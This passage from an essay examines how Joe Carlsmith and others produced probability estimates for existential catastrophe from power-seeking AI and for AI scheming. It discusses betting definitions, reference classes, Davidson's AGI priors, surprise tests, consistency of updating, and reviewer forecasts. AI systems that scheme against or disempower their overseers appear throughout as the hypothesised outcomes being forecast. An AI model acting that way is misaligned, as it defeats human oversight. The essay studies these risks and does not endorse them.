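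The interest matters even more over the period in Carlsmith's report. Suppose that in 2021 a lender wanted a return of 5% a year above inflation on $100 until 2070. If she were certain of repayment, she would ask for about $1,092. If she thought there was a 5% chance of a catastrophe that would prevent repayment, she would ask for about $1,150. The difference is about a tenth of a percentage point of interest a year, far too small to distinguish from ordinary doubts about whether a borrower will repay after 49 years. So a bet paid in advance may reveal that someone expects the world to end soon, but it could hardly reveal a credence like Carlsmith's 5%.

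### Beliefs without bets

Some philosophers object to defining credences by bets even when the prize keeps its value. Rabinowicz and Eriksson, in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, argue that whether a person accepts a bet depends on how strongly she would believe the claim once offered the bet, which may differ from how strongly she believes it now. If a stranger at the station offers generous odds that a train will run, a passenger may start to wonder what the stranger knows. Ramsey had already noticed that proposing a bet may change a person's opinion.

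Betting on a claim can also affect whether the claim is true. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, which traces that interpretation to Ramsey and de Finetti, covers these cases too. For example, a woman alone in a house may be almost certain that nobody there will place a bet today, but she would be foolish to bet on it, because her bet would make the claim false. This matters little for Carlsmith's premises, because an imaginary $100 offer gives him no new information and does not affect the development of AI.

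Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek make a broader objection, rejecting definitions of degree of belief based on preferences and decisions in general, including betting. One of their examples is a Zen monk who has beliefs but is indifferent between all outcomes. He might be much more confident of rain than of snow, but he would have no preference between prizes that depended on them. They conclude that degree of belief should be a basic concept in the theory of rational belief and decision, not defined in terms of anything else.

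The calculation about disempowerment supports Eriksson and Hájek. If a credence were the point at which someone switches to the urn, a woman who expects money to become nearly useless would have a credence of 6% in the fifth premise. It seems more accurate to say that she is 40% confident and that the bet measures her confidence badly, just as a thermometer can give a wrong reading because temperature is not the height of the mercury. A drawback of Eriksson and Hájek's conclusion is that it leaves no simpler way to explain to a reader what 40% means. But someone who accepts it can still use bets to draw out an opinion, which is close to what Carlsmith says in footnote 4.

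### Explaining a number and producing it

A definition need not describe how people measure the thing defined. Scientists define the metre by the distance light travels in a tiny fraction of a second, but a carpenter uses a tape measure. Similarly, an author can explain what 40% means by describing a choice between prizes, yet arrive at that number without imagining any prize.

According to *Credence*, when somebody speaks of a "90% subjective credence", listeners can be fairly sure that she means the comparison between bets. Even if she does mean that, she may never have made the comparison, and readers could easily miss this.

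In one footnote of the scheming report, Carlsmith separates what his 25% means from how he arrived at it. He refers readers to footnote 4 for the meaning, then says that he is "just pulling a number from my gut". In the power-seeking report, he mentions no choice between prizes when he explains the six credences or describes how he checked them. He does write that our actions often express "bets" about the future, meaning that people act on assumptions about it even when they make no forecasts.

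Neither report documents a credence that Carlsmith produced by imagining bets. Footnote 4 describes only which prize he would choose, given an opinion he already had. If he had recorded the point at which he would switch to the urn for each premise, readers would know whether his 40% for the third premise was a firm preference or the middle of a range from, say, 25% to 55%.

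## Reference classes and other outside evidence

A reference class can give a number to someone who has no existing opinion for an imagined bet to draw out. For example, a life insurer can calculate the fraction of its past customers of a certain kind who died within a year, which statisticians call a base rate, and use it as the chance that a similar customer will die in the next year.

### Choosing what to count

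The insurer must first decide which past customers count as similar. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, use the example of a customer called Alice. No past customer is identical to Alice, so the insurer has to choose whether to group people by age, weight, medical history or some combination, and each choice can give a different death rate.

They also quote a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten of the 1,000 were former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% if we count everyone at the rodeo, 10% if we count former Boy Scouts and 33% if we count Canadians. (These figures contain a slip. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers unless one person belongs to both groups,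 and only ten people paid, so Alfred must have paid. The puzzle works if at least eleven people paid.)

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), noting that any person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. In the twentieth century, Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. An insurer would then use statistics for 60-year-old smokers rather than for all 60-year-olds. But the advice doesn't help with Alfred, because neither the Scouts nor the Canadians fall entirely within the other group, and the class of Canadian former Boy Scouts contains only him.

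Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every theory of probability that gives useful guidance, not only those that treat probabilities as frequencies. Someone who says that 40% is her own degree of confidence can avoid the problem only by treating all consistent sets of credences as equally good, and then her 40% gives nobody else a reason to rely on it. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that after we call a probability a credence, we still have to work out which facts about the world should constrain it.

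Roth and Tolbert show that the problem is less serious for someone who makes many predictions. Suppose a hospital has two models that disagree about which of several thousand patients will need readmission. The hospital can check what happened to the patients on whom the models disagree, find that at least one model was wrong about them, and correct it. This doesn't work for a prediction about a single case, like each of Carlsmith's premises.

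### The evidence behind the 65%

Carlsmith relies most openly on outside evidence for his first premise, that APS systems will be possible and affordable by 2070. Outside evidence here means evidence that doesn't come from the detailed arguments for a claim, such as base rates or other people's opinions. He says that his view comes partly from Open Philanthropy investigations by Ajeya Cotra, David Roodman and Tom Davidson, and he lists a few figures:

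- Cotra's model, which extrapolates from trends in machine learning and uses the human brain as a benchmark, gives more than 65% for "transformative" AI by 2070, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.
- In April 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median of 54% for machines matching human intelligence by 2040.
- In a 2017 survey, the median expert gave more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the wording, for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066. For the "full automation of labor" by the same date, the figure was 3% or 10%.

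Carlsmith warns that the experts' answers are inconsistent and deserve little weight. None of the figures he cites is about APS systems in particular, and he does not explain how he combined them. His 65% is close to Cotra's figure, but he doesn't say he took it from her. He says he could imagine going somewhat lower, though less than 10% would seem "weirdly confident".

### Davidson's calculation

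The clearest example of forecasting AI from past cases is Davidson's (2021) *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. Davidson estimates when researchers will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learns each year only how much effort has gone into the field and whether AGI exists yet. He then asks how likely this person should think it is that AGI will be developed by 2036.

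He begins with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of *N* days. Laplace's answer was (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which adds one imaginary day with a sunrise and one without to the record. He treats each year of AI research as a trial that could succeed or fail. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year, and about 20% over the 16 years to 2036.

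Davidson rejects this answer because the rule also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of developing AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. The rule's results also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. The chance of success in the first ten years is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

He therefore replaces the 50% with a much lower starting probability, which he estimates from reference classes. If the chance of success in the first year is 1 in *N*, then under his preferred settings each failed year adds one to *N*. A chance of 1 in 300 in 1956 becomes 1 in 364 after 64 failures. In general, after *n* failed years, the chance of success within the next *k* years is:

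*k* / (*N* − 1 + *n* + *k*)

With *N* = 300, *n* = 64 and *k* = 16, this is 16/379, or about 4%.

The table lists his four reference classes and the starting probability he takes from each. The third column applies the formula above.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036 | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1 in 3,000; conservatively 1 in 300; optimistically 1 in 50 | At least 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% | Most |
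| Technologies with a large impact that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, or more strictly 1 in 300 | Below 8.9%, or 4.2% | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 6.4% | Least |

The mathematical conjectures have the best data, because the research group AI Impacts studied how long they take to resolve, but Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture resembles building AGI. The class he finds most informative has much weaker data. He lists 11 examples of scientific and technological success, which took a median of 75 years, and acknowledges that choosing successful fields biases the list. Even for this class, his lower bound and optimistic estimate lead to answers that differ by a factor of more than 20.

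He combines the four classes without a formula and settles on 1 in 300, "perhaps higher". He calls all the arguments fairly weak and says others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. His starting probability matters much more than the years of failure, which reduce 1 in 300 only to 1 in 364. He concludes that a forecast below about 5% for 2036 would mainly reflect a belief, held before any research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

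Davidson raises his estimate from 4% to 8% by measuring effort in other ways. Besides calendar years, he counts years of work by researchers and increases in computing power. Both were growing quickly, so more trials would take place before 2036, and his central estimates on these measures are 8% and 15%. He gives each of the three measures a starting weight of 30%, and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusts the weights according to how probable each version had made success by 2020. This gives 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give from 1% to 18% by 2036, and from 5% to 35% by 2100. He set the starting weights by intuition, so the calculation depends partly on gut estimates, but he shows where they enter, and a reader can change them and recalculate.

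Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains Davidson's model. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where it was also posted, objected that AI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the model useless. Davidson had already conceded that research is not literally a series of trials with a constant chance of success. He tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades its yearly chance of success was within a factor of two of his own model's. This result supports his choice of model but doesn't make the starting probability easier to choose.

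### The distance from Davidson to Carlsmith

Even the highest of Davidson's three main estimates, 35% by 2100, is about half of Carlsmith's 65% for 2070. If we extend the simple formula to 2070, it gives 12%. Using 12% for the first premise would lower Carlsmith's final figure from 5% to about 1%.

The two estimates need not conflict. APS systems could arrive much earlier than AGI, because they only have to outperform people at some tasks that confer power, whereas AGI has to manage virtually all cognitive tasks. Davidson also deliberately leaves out evidence about how capable AI systems already are and how fast they are improving. He offers his result as a starting point to update with such evidence, and Carlsmith had plenty of it. So Carlsmith did not get 65% from Davidson's base rates alone. Much of the difference must come from other forecasts or his own judgement, and he doesn't record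 how much each contributed.

### Two doubts without sizes

Carlsmith also brings outside evidence into the power-seeking report through two general doubts, which he calls "outside view" doubts and states just before his six credences.

One is that his whole picture feels like "a very specific way things could go". He thinks people can make some specific forecasts, such as that the climate will be hotter, but he has a sense that visions of the future "of this type" are generally wrong, often in ways the people discussing them never considered. He adds "(whatever that is)" after "of this type", so he has not defined the class. Without a definition, nobody can list the past visions and count how many came true, and "generally wrong" could mean 60% or 99%.

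The other is his concern that the friends and colleagues he talks to most are already worried about AI. A footnote adds that the same goes for him, since he chose to write the report and to work on existential risk. He expects this to distort his thinking in ways that are hard to correct. How much to correct for it should depend on why his colleagues are worried. Their agreement is some evidence that the arguments are right if good arguments persuaded them, but much weaker evidence if they were inclined to worry anyway. Estimates from people outside this circle, such as the superforecasters who later considered the same premises, offer a partial check.

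Carlsmith tried to "hazily incorporate" these doubts but doesn't say how large either adjustment was. Even a fairly small one would have mattered. If he had lowered each of his first five credences by a tenth of its value, his 40% for the third premise would have started at about 44%, and his final figure without the adjustment would have been 8.7% instead of 5.1%. A reader who shares his doubts therefore can't tell whether lowering the 5% further would count them twice.

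### Base rates and analogies

Carlsmith also compares AI with a few historical cases, but he doesn't calculate frequencies from them. He uses the history of climate change to show that early warnings may not be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. The issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse in 2021. He notes that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause, but he still finds the comparison "sobering".

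Other cases make him more hopeful that people would respond. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. He thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted more proliferation and use of nuclear weapons than had happened by 2021. People have also refrained from cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons.

These cases show that a response can fail or succeed, but not how often it succeeds. The success rate depends on which cases are included. It is 75% for these four, but 50% if overfishing and antibiotic resistance are added as failures. To produce a base rate, Carlsmith would need a rule for which technologies and problems to include, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and he doesn't claim to have one.

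To tell a reference class from an analogy, Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed asking whether the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from each other. Power-seeking AI probably fails this test, because none of the technologies in these examples makes its own plans. Carlsmith draws a similar contrast when he says that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

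Carlsmith is similarly cautious about a popular analogy with chimpanzees, which he calls "suggestive, but far from airtight". Some people argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so people should be wary of building anything more intelligent than themselves. But chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can steer much of AI development.

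### Kokotajlo's objection

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people should stop using the term “outside view” because it covers too many different methods. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, and he guesses that only about 20% of its uses still involve one. He has heard people use it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods by intuition, correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He worries that the good reputation of reference-class forecasting gives these other methods undeserved credibility.

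One of Kokotajlo's examples closely resembles Carlsmith's doubt about his colleagues, though Kokotajlo does not discuss the power-seeking report. In it, someone notices that their community attracts people who think AI is very important, and adjusts their forecast to compensate. Kokotajlo objects that such people decide by intuition how much to adjust and don't consider biases in other directions. By contrast, he mentions Davidson's four classes as a case where someone who says "outside view" does have reference classes and data.

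In a critical review posted below Kokotajlo's article, the reviewer defended the term, arguing that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful distinction. Kokotajlo replied that the reviewer's more moderate advice to say more specifically what one means was sensible, but he still stood by his own advice.

The strongest reply in favour of base rates is that even a rough one can improve accuracy, because people often forecast complex social events badly when they rely only on their own account of how things work. The best participants in forecasting tournaments also did well, even though each question had many possible reference classes and they had no rule for choosing between them. The reference class problem may therefore matter less in practice than the rodeo puzzle suggests.

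One defender of this view gave an example from AI. Some people had argued that AI systems had recently reached the intelligence of insects, at the same time as computers reached the processing power of insect brains. They concluded that human-level AI should arrive at about the same time as human-level computing power. But the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar claim about insects decades earlier, and in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom dated insect-level AI to the 1970s. Someone who knew this history had a reason to distrust the new claim even before finding a fault in the argument.

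Tournament results are weaker evidence for using base rates about AGI, because many tournament questions had close precedents. Kokotajlo points out that the outside view would work much better if people had already seen many transitions to AGI. Still, a rough count could improve on an unexplained adjustment. For example, someone could collect detailed forecasts of technological change from the 1950s to the 1980s and check how many came true. This would quantify Carlsmith's doubt about specific visions of the future, and people could then argue about which forecasts to include.

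## How authors tested their own numbers

Authors can test a credence by checking whether it fits with their other beliefs. They might imagine that the claim has proved true and ask how surprised they would be, reword the argument and estimate the probability again, or change the inputs and see how much the result changes. This is much faster than collecting old forecasts and checking how many came true, which would take a researcher months.

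### Surprise in coin tosses

Most people find it hard to picture a 5% chance but have some feeling for a run of heads. Four flips of a fair coin all land heads 6.25% of the time, so an author who gives a claim 5% should be slightly more surprised to learn that it is true than to see four heads in a row.

A formula in *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019), a paper on how artificial systems could model what people are thinking, converts any other credence. It measures surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability that someone gave an event beforehand. With logarithms to base 2, the answer is a number of heads in a row:

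surprise = −log<sub>2</sub>(probability)

The table applies this to Carlsmith's credences.

| Claim | Credence | Heads in a row if true | Heads in a row if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible and affordable | 65% | 0.62 | 1.51 |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 0.32 | 2.32 |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 1.32 | 0.74 |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 0.62 | 1.51 |
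| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 1.32 | 0.74 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.07 | 4.32 |
| All six premises | 5.1% | 4.28 | 0.08 |
| Scheming, under the 2023 report's conditions | 25% | 2.00 | 0.42 |

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the surprises for the six premises add up to the surprise for the whole argument, apart from rounding.

To test a credence, a person uses the table backwards. Suppose a woman puts the chance that all six premises are true at 5%. She imagines learning in 2070 that they all came true, and expects she would be about as surprised as if a coin had landed heads twice in a row. Her credence is then nearer 25%, and she should either raise the 5% or work out why her feeling is wrong. *Belief and Surprise* (2013) similarly proposes that an event surprises us to the extent that we were confident it would not happen.

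The coin-toss test works better for Carlsmith's conclusion than for his premises. A 1% event is as surprising as 6.6 heads in a row and a 5% event as surprising as 4.3, and people may be able to feel that difference. But if he had given the third premise 50% instead of 40%, learning that it was true would have been less surprising by only a third of a coin toss, and probably no one can feel a difference that small.

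An improbable event also need not be surprising. Heads, tails, tails, heads is as improbable as four heads, but nobody remarks on it. *Belief and Surprise* cites Warren Weaver's 1948 measure of surprise, which allows for this by dividing the average probability of the outcomes by the probability of the one that occurred. If we treat the 16 possible sequences as separate outcomes, each scores 1, meaning no surprise. If we ask only whether the coin will land heads four times, four heads scores about 14. The comparison with a credence therefore works only if the person has four heads in mind before the coin is tossed.

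Surprise also depends on temperament and conviction. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) gives the example of three colleagues who each give a candidate a 25% chance of selection. If that candidate is selected, the colleague who was not committed to any opinion is less surprised than the other two. Carlsmith calls his credences "unstable" and asks readers to hold them lightly, so he might feel little surprise however a premise turned out, even if his number for it were good.

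### Surprise in Carlsmith's writing

Carlsmith does not describe a surprise test in the passages where he explains his credences, which are the last section and appendix of the power-seeking report and the introduction and summing-up of the scheming report. The closest he comes in the power-seeking report is saying that he would feel much less worried if he learned that one or more of the premises were false. Imagining that outcome helps him check whether he chose premises that matter, but not whether 40% is too high. He also says it "seems unsurprising" if people struggle to respond adequately to power-seeking AI, but gives no probability for this.

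In the scheming report, Carlsmith says that scheming seems more plausible when he really tries to picture a model that understands its situation and coherently pursues goals. His 25% estimate already assumes such a model, so he could have learned from the exercise that he hadn't fully taken the assumption into account. He doesn't say whether it changed the number.

Carlsmith (2023) wrote much more about surprise in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, an essay from between the launch of GPT-4 and the scheming report. He recalls that he had expected AI language models to improve quickly, yet part of him was still surprised when he tried the latest ones. He also describes an experiment from April 2023, in which researchers put 25 AI agents into a simulated environment and the agents organised a Valentine's Day party. Reading about it made him feel, at a gut level, more inclined to believe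 that we might all be living in a computer simulation. But a friend had told him months earlier that agents like these were coming, and he had not doubted it.

If he had been 95% sure that he would see such agents, their arrival should have surprised him less than a tenth as much as one coin toss landing heads. He concluded that his gut feeling hadn't reflected information he already had. In this version of the test, the author doesn't have to guess how surprised he would be, but he has to wait until the event happens.

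### Credences that average out

*Predictable updating about AI risk* is mostly about a test that people can apply right away. Carlsmith had noticed that people who are not worried about AI often become worried when a company releases an impressive new model. He argues that if they can predict this change, they should be more worried now.

A person's credence today should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she is at 10% and is about to read a report that has an even chance of moving her to 18% or to 2%. Those average to 10%, so her credences are consistent. If she instead expected an even chance of 18% or 10%, the average would be 14%, and her credence should already be 14%.

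Carlsmith shows that this doesn't prevent someone from predicting the direction in which her credence will move, though people sometimes think it does. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate won an election, and is about to read the result in a newspaper, should be 99% sure that her credence will rise to 100%. The 1% chance of a fall to zero balances the 99% chance of a small rise.

The principle also limits the chance anyone should give to a large rise in their credence. Suppose she is at 5% and thinks there is a chance *q* that she will later be at 10% or more. Even if her credence fell to zero in every other case, her average future credence would be at least *q* × 10%. That average can't exceed 5%, so *q* can't exceed one half. In general, the chance that a credence will grow to at least *x* times its present size is at most 1/*x*.

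This limit is severe for very small credences. Carlsmith applies it to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had once put the risk at one in five million. Anyone with that credence should be at least 99.99% sure that they will never see evidence that raises it above 0.2%.

Carlsmith thinks people break the rule because their guts do not react to a distant event. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart". Asked today, she says that the chance of catastrophe would be 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which gives:

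0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

But if she met the model, she would be frightened and say 50%. Using that figure for the first case gives an overall probability of 42%. The gap between her two estimates also exposes her, in principle, to a Dutch book. She might agree today that, if the model turns out to be scary smart, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, then value that ticket at $50 once she sees the model.

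### The test applied to the 5%

Carlsmith made the same check on his own number, but only after publishing it. He had given 65% to the premise that APS systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, and about 5% to catastrophe. Dividing the 5% by the 65% gives about 8%. In effect, he was predicting that when such systems became possible, he would on average put the risk of catastrophe at about 8%. On reflection, he expected to be "very scared" at that point and to put the risk well above 8%.

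He raised his estimate to more than 10%. He doesn't say whether he kept the 65%, but if he did, he would put the risk above 15% once APS systems became possible. His essay doesn't give the credence he expected to have at that point, so the test shows that 5% was too low but not how he arrived at the new figure.

Some increase would have been consistent with Carlsmith's original numbers, as he explains with an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace. A man in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and he expects to see a sign after one mile if there is no waterfall. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill him, so he puts his chance of dying at 8%. He should be 80% sure that he will see no sign after one mile and raise that estimate to 10%.

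In his 2021 report, Carlsmith gave a 65% probability to his first premise, that APS systems would be possible. Learning that it was true would by itself raise his overall estimate of the risk from 5% to 8%. A predictable rise of three percentage points was consistent with those numbers, but he should have thought a doubling no more than 50% likely. He later asks whether he had received enough worrying evidence to justify doubling his estimate, and answers that he may have, or that he may simply have been wrong in 2021.

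The test assumes that the future credence is better than the present one. Someone with a phobia of flying knows she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't become more worried today. Carlsmith says that whether to trust one's future credence is a judgement call. He generally trusts his future self, who will have seen far more evidence, and he thinks he should also do so if his future self turns out to be less afraid.

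The rule also assumes that people have settled expectations about their own future opinions. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed to give the probability that the next US president will be a potato. She says one in 10<sup>50</sup>, then changes it to one in 10<sup>40</sup>. Under the rule, that change should have had less than one chance in a billion, but she has only made up two numbers. A change from 5% to 10% is more meaningful, though it could also come partly from making up numbers. He warns people not to keep a new estimate low merely to make the old one look reasonable.

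Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put about 25% on scheming by the first AI systems capable of replacing top human experts. In a 2025 post called "How will we update about scheming?", he asked how much of his uncertainty would be resolved before those systems arrived. The rule that his current credence should equal the probability-weighted average of his possible future credences doesn't settle this. He could still be at 25% when the systems arrive, or he could have a 25% chance of becoming certain that they are scheming and a 75% chance of becoming certain that they aren't. Both cases average 25%, but people would know which systems to distrust only in the second.

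*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* reports that its author's credence in scheming fell from about 25% to about 15% for the first AI systems able to make AI safety research ten times faster. The rule constrains this fall much less than Carlsmith's rise. Someone at 25% could consistently have assigned a probability of up to 88% to later being at 15% or below. But the 25% is a reconstruction of what the author "might have guessed in 2022", and people can misremember an old opinion as closer to their new one than it was.

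### The same argument in other words

Carlsmith included one check in the power-seeking report itself. He was concerned that the answer might depend on how many premises he used. If people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, each extra premise will push the product down. He also thought that asking about doom might produce different answers from asking about safety. In the appendix, he therefore restated the argument with three premises instead of six, then rewrote both versions in positive terms.

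| By 2070: | Credence that this is true | Credence in the positive version, that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 35% |
| Safe APS systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy. | 35% | 65% |
| Deployed unsafe systems will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. | 20% | 80% |

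As before, each credence assumes that the dangerous possibilities above it have come about. Multiplying the middle column gives 4.55%, which he rounds to 5%.

The 35% replaces the 40% in the longer version because the short version does not assume strong incentives to build APS systems. Without those incentives, Carlsmith expects fewer unsafe systems to look worth deploying. We can work out what his two figures imply about that case. With an 80% chance of strong incentives:

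0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%

So he must have thought the premise about 15% likely without strong incentives, which fits his explanation.

The totals are less consistent. The three new premises are true whenever all six original ones are, so the short argument must be at least as probable as the long one, but its total is 4.55% and the long argument's is 5.14%. He would have had to raise the 20% to at least 22.6% to remove the conflict. The difference is small, and he rounds both totals to 5%.

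This near-agreement only modestly supports the 5%. Carlsmith says he tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions, so he was not estimating the short one from scratch. He doubts that the exercise removes much bias, especially because he had become used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He found the cross-checking "at least somewhat helpful", but doesn't say it changed any number.

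The positive versions are weaker evidence still. Every credence in them is exactly 100% minus the credence in the matching negative version. The six-premise one, for instance, has 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%. Once he had chosen these complements, the total could not come out differently. In the short positive version, humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if the first premise fails, or if the first holds and the second fails, or if the first two hold and the third fails:

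35% + (65% × 65%) + (65% × 35% × 80%) = 95.45%

This is 100% minus 4.55%, and it would still have matched if all three original credences had been badly wrong.

A positive version of a premise can expose a framing effect only if the author estimates it afresh. If Carlsmith had put the six premises away for a month and then estimated a 45% chance, instead of 60%, that safe systems would be manageable to build, he would have learned that the wording was affecting him. He may have reconsidered each premise this way and reached the same figures, but the appendix shows only the complements of his original estimates. Estimating the conclusion directly, without looking at the premises, would have been another independent check. Superforecasters later gave both kinds of estimate for his argument.

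The positive wording eventually helped him. In the 2023 essay, he objected that his 5% estimate implied he was about 92% confident of a good outcome in a world with APS systems. The short positive version in his appendix already implied almost the same thing. If APS systems are possible, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 65% plus 35% times 80%, or 93%. He could have calculated this in April 2021, but the number seems to have bothered him only when he imagined facing such systems.

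### Low inputs, high inputs and moods

The power-seeking report also includes a sensitivity test, which changes a calculation's inputs to show how much the result depends on them. Carlsmith says in a footnote that low-end estimates for all the premises gave a final figure of about 1%, and high-end estimates gave about 40%. He does not list the estimates.

Moderate doubts about each premise are enough to produce a range from 1% to 40%, so such a wide range doesn't have to mean he knew almost nothing. The table shows the overall probability when all six premises have the same credence.

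| Credence in each of six premises | Credence in all six |
|---|---|
| 46% | 0.9% |
| 61% | 5.2% |
| 86% | 40.5% |

The middle row is close to Carlsmith's result. An author who thinks each step is about 61% likely, but could accept anything from 46% to 86%, must also accept an overall range as wide as Carlsmith's.

Both ends of the range require every premise's probability to be off in the same direction. If the errors were unrelated, estimates that were too high would partly offset those that were too low. Carlsmith modeled unrelated errors in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet program that draws values at random from ranges the user enters, and found that this narrowed the range somewhat. For example, if the probability of each of six premises is equally likely to be anywhere from 46% to 86%, independently of the others, the product of the six probabilities falls between roughly 4% and 15% about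 nine times in ten.

Errors in the premises' probabilities are probably related. Someone who overestimates how careful companies will be is likely to set the probability of the fourth premise too low, and perhaps the fifth as well. Carlsmith notes that sampling misses some of these correlations. His range of 1% to 40% corresponds to perfectly correlated errors and independent sampling to uncorrelated ones, so a reasonable range should lie between the two.

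The range is also lopsided, since the low figure is about a fifth of 5% and the high figure is eight times 5%. Suppose Carlsmith had thought that further study had a 25% chance of taking him to 1%, a 50% chance of leaving him at 5% and a 25% chance of taking him to 40%. The average is nearly 13%, and under the averaging rule from the 2023 essay, that should already have been his credence. These weights are invented, and a much smaller weight on 40% would give a lower average. Still, an author who reports 5% as his central estimate and takes 40% seriously should check whether 5% is also his average. Carlsmith says only that variation towards higher risk might seem especially worrying.

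In the same footnote, Carlsmith says that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations were on his mind. The premises and the published evidence did not change between these estimates. A catastrophe would be about as surprising as tossing three heads in a row at the high end of that range, and nearly seven at the low end.

A reader of the 2023 essay pointed out that swings like this are hard to reconcile with the averaging rule. Someone who moves between 20% and 30% and follows the rule should give each rise a chance of at most two in three and each fall a chance of at most seven in eight, so ten complete swings should have a chance of less than half a percent. Carlsmith replied that this sounded right. His own swings were wider. A rise from 1% to 10% should have had a chance of at most 10%, and a fall back to 1% a chance of at most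 91%. Someone at 1% who follows the rule should therefore put the chance of three such round trips at less than one in a thousand.

Katja Grace suggested to Carlsmith that his estimates vary instead because people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others he notices how many specific things would have to happen for AI systems to take over. If both moods draw on real evidence, neither day's number is his considered opinion. An author could deal with this by writing down an estimate on twenty different days, each time before looking at the earlier ones, and publishing the average and the spread. Carlsmith does not say whether his 5% was such an average or the number he favoured when he finished the report.

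## The same questions put to reviewers and superforecasters

Carlsmith could find inconsistencies in his estimates by rechecking them, but he couldn't learn that way which numbers other people would choose after reading the same arguments. Open Philanthropy asked a dozen reviewers for their credences in the six premises, and later paid for a group of superforecasters to give theirs.

### The reviewers' form

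Each reviewer read a draft of the power-seeking report and filled in a form of about twenty questions. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, answered as someone "less steeped in the AI debate". Ben Garfinkel, whose form has the same title, had already read earlier drafts and discussed them with Carlsmith.

The form follows the report's order. It summarises Carlsmith's argument for each stage, asks whether the reviewer finds it persuasive, and then asks for a "rough probability" for each premise. Each premise includes its conditions in full, so the fifth begins with an instruction to assume the first four.

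Open Philanthropy's instructions to reviewers said it was "just looking for a loose sense of your epistemic relationship to the claim". It described the claims as imprecise and said it preferred even rough probabilities to words like "plausible". If a reviewer followed these instructions, we shouldn't read much into whether they answered 63% or 65%.

In a footnote, Open Philanthropy offered one possible definition of the probabilities, based on a choice between $10,000 prizes. Carlsmith's 2020 footnote uses a similar choice, but in Open Philanthropy's version one prize depends on the roll of a ten-sided die, so the chance of winning it is known. Open Philanthropy did not ask reviewers to make such comparisons for the premises.

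Near the end, the form lists Carlsmith's six credences and his total of about 5%. Reviewers are then asked to comment on those numbers and to give their own overall probability. They had also seen the numbers in the draft. Open Philanthropy could have measured how much his figures anchored the reviewers' estimates by removing the figures from half the copies, much as Northcraft and Neale varied the listing price they showed to estate agents.

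### Twelve sets of answers

The reviewers included philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Two of them, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist, stayed anonymous. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

The table gives the published credences as percentages. The last column is the product of the six credences, for comparison with the overall figure, which reviewers did not have to calculate by multiplying them.

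| Reviewer | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to make safe | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
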